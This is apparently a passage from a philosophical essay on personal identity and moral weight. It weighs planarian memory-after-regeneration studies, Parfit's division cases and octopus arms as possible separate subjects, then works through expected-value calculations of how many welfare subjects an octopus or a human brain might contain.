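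Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, tried again, using cameras and a computer to track the worms. For ten days they kept one group in rough-floored dishes and another in smooth-floored dishes, and fed both groups liver. Later they put each worm alone in a rough dish with a smear of liver under a bright blue light. Planarians avoid light, but a worm should venture into it to eat sooner if the dish is familiar. The computer recorded how long each worm took to spend three minutes in a row in the lit quarter of the dish.

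A day after the last training meal, Shomrat and Levin cut the heads off some worms, far enough back to remove the whole brain, and tested the worms once new heads had grown. Some of these worms, from both groups, ate one meal in a rough dish as a reminder four days before the test.

| Worms | Number that fed | Median time, trained on rough floor | Median time, trained on smooth floor |
|---|---|---|---|
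| Intact, 4 days after training | 454 | 6.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Intact, 12 to 15 days after training | 140 | 5.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| New head, no reminder | 335 | 10.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| New head, one reminder meal | 210 | 7.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

Without a reminder, the regrown worms showed no sign of remembering. After a reminder, 79.5% of the worms that had known the rough floor before losing their heads fed within eight minutes, compared with 64.5% of the others. Psychologists call it *savings* when an animal relearns something faster than it would have learned it from scratch.

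The evidence for savings is fairly weak. Shomrat and Levin looked for it after the plain test had shown no effect, and used one-sided statistical tests, which consider only a difference in the expected direction. For the feeding times, the one-sided test put the probability of chance alone producing so large a difference at 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just over the usual limit of 0.05.

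It is also unclear what the tails kept. Training may have made nerves in the skin more sensitive to rough surfaces, which could have helped the new brain learn faster. In that case, the tails passed on heightened sensitivity rather than a memory. Shomrat and Levin think this less likely, because the worms had to leave the edge of the dish and cross into the light, which is more than a reflex, but they cannot rule it out.

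Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence. In *Preservation of Conditioned Behavior Based on UV Light Sensitivity* (2022), Shimojo, Shimojo and colleagues paired weak ultraviolet light with electric shocks until the light alone made 20 planarians contort. They then cut the worms in half and exposed the tails to the light two and three days later, before new brains could have fully grown. A neural network that had learned to recognise whole worms' reactions classified more than 90% of the tails' reactions as the kind that shocks produce, compared with 22% of reactions to the light before the worms were trained. But the team reported no tests of tails from untrained worms, so cutting alone may have changed how the tails reacted to light.

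*Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* (Samuel, Hakes and colleagues, 2026) did include untrained pieces. Planarians normally prefer rough surfaces, but 15 worms preferred a smooth one after 12 days of being given sugar water on it. The researchers then cut each worm into a head and a tail and put the pieces on the rough side of a dish. Half an hour later, 27 of the 30 pieces were on the smooth side, compared with 4 of 20 pieces from untrained worms. The difference is large, but the pieces of each group seem to have shared a dish, so one piece may have influenced where another went. The test after regrowth began with only six worms trained on sugar alone.

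In September 2026, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman reported in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* that they could not teach planarians to associate light with shock. They closely followed a 1960s method in which worms had gained about 1.4 responses to light with each block of training, but their own worms' responses did not increase. Human scorers also often disagreed. When at least one of two scorers thought a worm had contracted, both thought so only 22% of the time.

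This counts against McConnell's early work. It also casts some doubt on Shimojo's result, because Kelso and colleagues tried weak ultraviolet light with shocks on the same species and saw no learning, though they gave far fewer trials. It has much less bearing on Shomrat and Levin's work, which used a different species and rewarded worms with food in a familiar place. Kelso and colleagues accept that planarians can learn something. They point out that a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid things, and a planarian's brain has at least 10,000.

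### Which worm is the old one?

If the tails do keep something, both pieces of a worm that splits inherit part of what it learned. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review, concludes that planarians could therefore pass on the effects of experience through their most common way of reproducing. On a theory that makes identity depend on memory, both pieces would then have a claim to be the original worm, as in My Division. Their claims are unequal, though, because the head piece keeps the brain that did the learning, while the tail piece in Shomrat and Levin's experiment kept a trace that appeared only after a reminder. Locke's theory was also about remembering one's own past experiences, and a worm that eats sooner on a rough floor need not remember having been there.

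If identity depends on the brain, the head piece is the old worm and the tail piece grows into a new one. According to Speaks, Parfit cared about the brain because it carries our psychological continuity. That reason is weaker for flatworms to the extent that other tissues carry some of their learning. The same conclusion does not follow for people, who cannot regrow a brain and then show what they remember.

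Animalists might ask instead which piece continues the original worm's life. Hermida argues that an organism can survive losing most of its body as long as it still regulates its own life, giving the example of an imaginary fat cat that loses 75% of its mass in surgery. When a planarian is cut in two, both pieces regulate their own lives. So an animalist who ignored the brain would have two equally good candidates for the original worm and would have to say, as Parfit did of himself, that the original ceases to exist.

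On this view, if somebody destroys the head, the tail has no rival and seems to be the old worm with a regrown head. If somebody keeps the head alive in another dish, the tail is not the old worm, although nothing about the tail is different. It is strange that an animal's survival should depend on what happens in another dish. Parfit would reply that the choice is only between two descriptions of the same events, which is easier to accept about a worm than about oneself. He compares it to a club that stops meeting and, years later, starts again with the same name and rules. We can know everything that happened without deciding whether it is the same club.

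### Whose arm is it now?

When an octopus loses an arm, the simplest description is that it has lost a part, as a person might lose a finger. This may look like another case of division because the severed arm can grip and recoil for hours, but the octopus keeps its brain, its mouth and seven arms, remembers what it learned and goes on feeding itself. On theories of identity based on memory, the brain or the continuing life of an organism, the octopus is the original animal and the arm is not.

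When an amoeba divides, each new amoeba can feed, grow and divide again. An octopus's severed arm never grows into another octopus. It dies within hours because it lacks the organs it needs to maintain itself, which is the reason Aristotle gave for the death of divided insects. The octopus later grows a new arm and remains the same animal, just as a wooden ship, in an example of Parfit's, remains the same ship when its owners replace its planks over the years.

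The arm might still become a subject of experience. Carls-Diamante suggested that an arm's experiences may be separate only after it has left the body. If so, a new subject begins to exist when the arm is cut off and lasts for an hour or two. The octopus would still be the same animal, but something could have experiences without being an organism, since the arm can't keep itself alive.

One could also say that the octopus's subject divides, with some of it going to the arm. This would resemble My Division only if the arm took a good share of what the octopus remembered and wanted. It would probably take very little, because octopuses seem to learn in the brain. If the subject divided at all, the split would be very unequal, and the rest of the octopus would be its obvious continuation.

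Someone who thinks an octopus contains nine subjects would say that the arm was already one of them and the cut merely isolated it. If the octopus grew a new arm, a new subject would presumably grow with it, so the octopus would have housed ten subjects in its life, though never more than nine at once. Watching the severed arm cannot show whether this is right, because it would grip and recoil the same way if its experiences began at the cut, or if it had none. Until somebody shows that a severed arm feels something, there is no good reason to say more than that the octopus has lost a part.

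### Dividing for ten minutes

A mind might also divide and then rejoin. In another of Parfit's cases, *My Physics Exam*, he has fifteen minutes left for a question and sees two ways of answering it. He can divide his mind at will, so he works on a different calculation in each half for ten minutes, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. While divided, he has two streams of consciousness, each containing only one of the calculations. Afterwards he remembers doing both.

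Parfit thought that only one person takes this exam. Dorr (2006) notes that Parfit expected even people who believe in a self beyond the brain, the body and experiences to agree. This seems right, since there is one body throughout and everything that happens in the two streams ends up in one memory. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit likewise held that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness but does not contain two people. He added that in a sense the number of people is none, because he thought a person is nothing more than a body, a brain and a series of connected experiences.

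Godfrey-Smith proposes that an octopus is sometimes unified and sometimes lets its arms act on their own, so there may be a natural case. Suppose that, while an octopus watches a fish, one arm explores a crevice and has experiences of its own. A few minutes later the octopus attends to the arm, and its brain gains access to what the arm found. This would be like the exam, except that the brain would do much more of the thinking than the arm.

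If nothing the arm felt ever reached the brain, the case would be closer to one from Parfit's own life. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the last half hour. He once found a letter under his razor that he must have written to himself during such a half hour. Most people would not say that somebody dies whenever one ends. But the octopus's brain would be having other experiences while the arm had its own. Speaks doubts that this difference matters much, because the two halves of the mind in the exam also have separate experiences at the same time.

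For animalists, none of this affects identity, because there is one living octopus before, during and after. Theories of psychological continuity that exclude branching have more trouble. Read strictly, they imply that the original ceases to exist at each separation, even if an octopus lets an arm wander twenty times a day. To avoid this, their defenders have to permit short branches, and any limit on how long a branch may last would be arbitrary.

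Lewis's method gives odd totals. If an octopus's experience splits into two streams and then rejoins, its history contains two routes, and so two overlapping subjects. After a second split there are four, and after ten there are 1,024, although there are never more than two streams at once. Lewis was writing about persons, and he could say that we should count only the streams that exist at a given time. But the total shows that his overlapping subjects have little to do with what we want to know about an octopus.

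People who count subjects by unified experience have to explain what happens when two subjects rejoin as well as when one divides. The two cannot both be identical to the single subject that follows, for the same reason that two halves of an insect cannot both be the insect. The natural answer for an octopus is that the brain's stream of experience continues each time, because it has nearly all the memories, and the arm's stream is a side branch that begins and ends. Some philosophers have proposed that a split-brain patient's consciousness divides only during experiments. That would be a harder case, because each stream would depend on a whole hemisphere and neither would clearly be the side branch.

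## Does an animal with several minds count for more morally?

If an octopus housed nine subjects and each could suffer, someone who hurt it might be hurting nine beings. The argument that an octopus would then count for more runs as follows:

1. A harm is bad because it makes life go worse for some being. A being whose life can go well or badly is a *welfare subject*.
2. The same harm to two welfare subjects is twice as bad as to one.
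3. An octopus houses nine welfare subjects.
4. Whatever harms the octopus harms all nine equally.
5. So harming an octopus is nine times as bad as it would be if the octopus housed one.

Even if an octopus had nine minds, the third step could be false, because a mind might be unable to suffer. The fourth could be false too, because an injury to one arm might not trouble the other minds.

### What an arm would need

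*Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* (Gottlieb, 2022) summarises a study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that was comparing ways of spending money on different species. Gottlieb starts with the two questions of the mind-first strategy: whether an octopus normally has more than one mind, and whether those minds are conscious. He then asks whether the minds can have experiences that feel good or bad, and whether harming one of them harms the others. He finds some evidence of several minds, but none that the extra ones are conscious or can feel anything pleasant or unpleasant, so he doesn't need to answer the last question.

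He asks about pleasant and unpleasant experiences because he assumes *experiential hedonism*, the view that only conscious experiences that feel good or bad can make a being's life go well or badly. On this view, an arm that tasted a crab without liking or disliking the taste would not be a welfare subject. Even an arm that felt pain might not qualify, because people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, say they feel pain but it doesn't bother them.

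Gottlieb's example of people in a vegetative state who yell or grimace is weak evidence that a creature can react to harm without feeling it. A reader objected that some people with this diagnosis can follow instructions. When doctors ask them to imagine playing tennis, scans show a distinctive pattern of brain activity. Gottlieb agreed that his was probably not the best example. But the objection does little to show that an octopus arm can feel harm, because the evidence that these patients are conscious comes from their following instructions, not from their grimaces.

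The assumption of hedonism matters more. Gottlieb and Fischer mention the unpopular view that anything with a mind is a welfare subject, even if the mind is unconscious, and they find it somewhat plausible. If it is right, evidence that octopus arms have minds is also evidence that the arms matter morally. But many people who hold this view also think that a conscious being has more at stake, so an unconscious arm would probably count for less than a conscious brain.

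### The arithmetic

Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the claim that an intact octopus normally houses up to nine welfare subjects, and 0.035 to the claim that this happens in rare circumstances, such as when an octopus has lost all its arms or its brain isn't controlling them. He thinks only the first claim should affect how we act, because octopuses seldom lose their arms before they die.

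The claim that the brain rarely stops controlling the arms is less certain. If Godfrey-Smith is right that an octopus's arms wander when its attention lapses, the brain might stop controlling them many times a day. The higher figure would then matter for how we treat ordinary octopuses.

Gottlieb reached these figures with a method a colleague suggested. He imagined judging the same evidence afresh ten times, then a hundred, then a thousand, and asked how often he would come to a different conclusion. A probability of 0.025 corresponds to 25 times in a thousand. The method seems better at measuring how steady someone's judgement is than how likely the conclusion is to be true, since a mistaken assumption would affect all thousand judgements. The figures are best read as an expression of his strong doubt that there are nine subjects.

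They still let us estimate how much the possibility should matter. If there is a 0.025 chance of nine subjects and a 0.975 chance of one, the expected number is:

0.025 × 9 + 0.975 × 1 = 1.2

The figure of 1.2 is an average over the possibilities, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 although no face shows that number. It doesn't mean that an octopus actually has 1.2 subjects, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson think some creatures might. Someone who wanted to minimise expected suffering would treat harm to an octopus as 20% worse than if it certainly had one subject. The expected number would reach two only if the probability of nine subjects were 0.125, five times Gottlieb's figure. For a split-brain patient, the highest probability of two subjects that Gottlieb allows is 0.1, which gives an expected number of 1.1.

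The figure of 1.2 also assumes that each arm suffers as much as the brain whenever the octopus is harmed. The table shows the results of dropping that assumption in different ways, with the probability kept at 0.025. Gottlieb gives no separate probability for exactly two subjects, so the two-subject row only illustrates the calculation.

| What is true if there is more than one subject | Total harm, if one subject's harm is 1 | Expected harm |
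|---|---|---|
| The brain and all eight arms suffer equally | 9 | 1.2 |
| Each arm suffers a tenth as much as the brain | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| Only the brain and the injured arm suffer, equally | 2 | 1.025 |
| There are two subjects, the brain and the arm network, which suffer equally | 2 | 1.025 |
| The arms have experiences, but never unpleasant ones | 1 | 1 |

Gottlieb's 0.025 already includes his doubt that the arms can feel anything unpleasant, so reducing it again for that reason would count the doubt twice. The figure does not account for how strongly they would feel it. Gottlieb notes that some subjects in an animal might have a much narrower range of welfare than others. An arm could also feel more than the brain, though nobody has given a reason to expect this. If each arm suffered twice as much as the brain, the expected harm would be 1.4.

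### Does every brain contain many subjects?

*What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022) argues that typical adult humans may well contain *non-agential subjects*, and that ethicists should pay more attention to this possibility. These are subjects within an organism whose experiences matter morally, but who are not responsible for some or all of the organism's choices.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (2022), examine an argument for this view:

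1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
2. If a part would be conscious in isolation, it is conscious even when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

A thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1978 supports the second step. He imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios, so that together they did for an hour what the neurons in one person's brain do. According to *functionalism*, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system, so the whole network would have that person's mind. The people holding the radios would presumably still be conscious. Block thought this counted against functionalism, but some philosophers accept that a conscious mind could be made of other conscious minds.

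People with one working hemisphere are the best evidence for the first step, but they do not support the second. Severed octopus arms grip more strongly than attached ones, which is a reason to doubt the second step, because a part that behaves differently in isolation may also feel different things.

If the argument were sound, a human brain could contain hundreds of subjects. It has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 400 times as many as a chicken's 220 million or so. Suppose there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons. Fischer and colleagues calculate that even if we give each of the two premises a probability of only 0.2, we should expect about 17 subjects in a human brain for every one in a chicken's.

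The difference grows further if we count smaller subsystems. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons and may be conscious, so perhaps groups of 10,000 neurons in a larger brain are conscious too. If we also give that idea a probability of 0.2, the expected number of subjects is 68,801 in a human and 177 in a chicken. The same calculation gives about 401 for an octopus with 500 million neurons, so the total would hardly change if its arms brought the number of larger subjects to nine.

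Low probabilities therefore have very different effects in the two disputes. A 0.025 chance of nine subjects rather than one adds only 0.2 to the expected total, because nine is a small number. Millions of possible subjects can dominate a calculation even when they are very unlikely to exist, so it is important to ask whether there is any good reason to believe in them.

Fischer and colleagues think there is little evidence that groups of neurons within a brain are conscious in their own right. Scientists test theories of consciousness mostly by finding brain activity that accompanies people's reports of their experiences. Even if some activity reliably accompanies these reports, other things with similar activity may not be conscious, including a group of neurons that can't report anything. Some scientists intend their theories to explain what consciousness is, but Fischer and colleagues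 consider those claims much less certain.

They add that functionalism does not support the view either. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. But the fly's neurons evolved to run a whole fly, whereas 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to make a small contribution to running a person. The two groups are very unlikely to be connected in the same way, so the fly's consciousness would give no reason to think that the human neurons are conscious.

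Even if the view were true, it would not necessarily favour helping humans over chickens. It would multiply the number of human subjects, but Fischer and colleagues argue that animals would have hidden subjects too, so the human advantage would be no more than about 400 to one. They cite estimates suggesting that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare have equal weight. If that figure were ten times too high, the chicken campaigns would still do more good per dollar.

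Theories that make small groups of neurons conscious would probably also make tiny animals conscious. There may be two million mites on your body, and about 20 quadrillion ants in the world. Anyone who took these numbers seriously might have to put ants before people. Someone could also propose the opposite, that small brains produce more intense feelings because they can do less to moderate them. Because both theories are hard to test, Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the view for now, or at most committing a limited share of resources to it.

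### One pain, two sufferers

So far we have assumed that each subject has its own pain. If two subjects can share one experience, as the Hogan twins perhaps do, we have to decide whether to count a shared pain once or twice.

Suppose surgeons link your brain to a friend's so that the two of you share every sensation in your left hand and nothing else. If somebody hits the hand with a hammer, there is only one sensation, but two people are in agony. Here it seems right to count sufferers rather than sensations, because it would be unfair for a doctor with limited painkillers to treat the two of you as one patient.

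In other cases, counting sufferers gives absurd results. If your head and your upper half also think, as in the thinking-parts problem, they have your headache too. A large person's headache would then be worse than a small person's, because a large person has more overlapping parts. Similarly, on Lewis's account of division, if one of two patients with equally bad headaches were going to divide next week, two persons would already share that patient's body. Yet this seems no reason to give that patient the only painkiller.

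On one proposal, we should count experiences, but how bad a pain is depends on the rest of the mind it belongs to. If you and a friend shared a sensation, each of you would still have your own fear, distress and frustrated plans, so there would be two lots of suffering. Your head and your whole body share all of these, so there is only one lot. For example, if the Hogan twins share the taste of ketchup but only one of them enjoys it, the taste itself is neither good nor bad.

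The proposal depends on the disputed claim that suffering requires a whole mind. If part of the brain makes a pain unpleasant before the rest of the mind affects it, much of what is bad about the hammer blow might be in the shared sensation, and counting experiences would again give too low a total. Some philosophers also object that pains are bad only because they are bad for whoever has them, so it makes no sense to count pains instead of sufferers. Defenders can reply that their account already makes suffering depend on a whole mind. But they have no clear answer for split-brain patients, whose two minds, if there are two, share a great deal but not everything.

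Gottlieb reports that Godfrey-Smith has considered a similar possibility in the octopus, where two subjects sometimes share one pain. If so, the arm might add little to the total harm of an injury, because it probably has few fears or plans for the pain to disrupt. If the arm instead had its own pain, separate from the brain's, counting both would not be double counting. On the natural reading of Crook's experiments, though, the arm feels nothing, so only the octopus's pain counts.

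### What to do without knowing the number

Most decisions about living octopuses don't depend on how many subjects they have. Injuring an arm probably hurts at least one subject, which is reason enough not to do it without good cause. A surgeon operating on an arm should use an anaesthetic for the octopus's sake, and if the anaesthetic blocks the arm's nerves, it would also protect any subject in the arm.

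Severed arms are different, because what happens to them no longer affects the octopus. In several of the experiments on movement, scientists pricked, squeezed or shocked such arms. If Gottlieb's figure of 0.035 is about right and a detached arm could suffer by itself, a scientist should treat each arm as having a small chance of being a subject in pain. That is a reason to use no more arms or shocks than the experiment needs, though hardly a reason to ban the research.

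The same applies to killing. Destroying an octopus's brain quickly may spare the subject that depends on it from suffering, but the arms can stay active long afterwards. Anyone who wants to allow for subjects in the arms would choose a method that also stops activity there, and would not cut up or cook arms that are still responding. But killing an octopus with nine subjects would not necessarily be nine times as bad. On a hedonist view, death harms a subject by depriving it of good experiences, and we have no evidence that an arm enjoys anything.

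A 20% adjustment is small compared with the other uncertainties a charity faces when choosing which animals to help. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates for chicken campaigns that range from 5,000 to 45,000 times the value of the best health charities. The charity would probably learn more by finding out how badly octopuses suffer, and how cheaply it could prevent this, than by trying to settle how many subjects each one has.

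Having two subjects would not entitle a split-brain patient to two votes or two places in a lifeboat, because we usually give these things to persons, and Schechter thinks the patient is one person. But we can't tell from this how much the patient suffers. If a patient like TJ injured her left hand and said that it didn't hurt, a doctor should also watch her face and the hand's movements, in case something in her felt a pain that she could not report.
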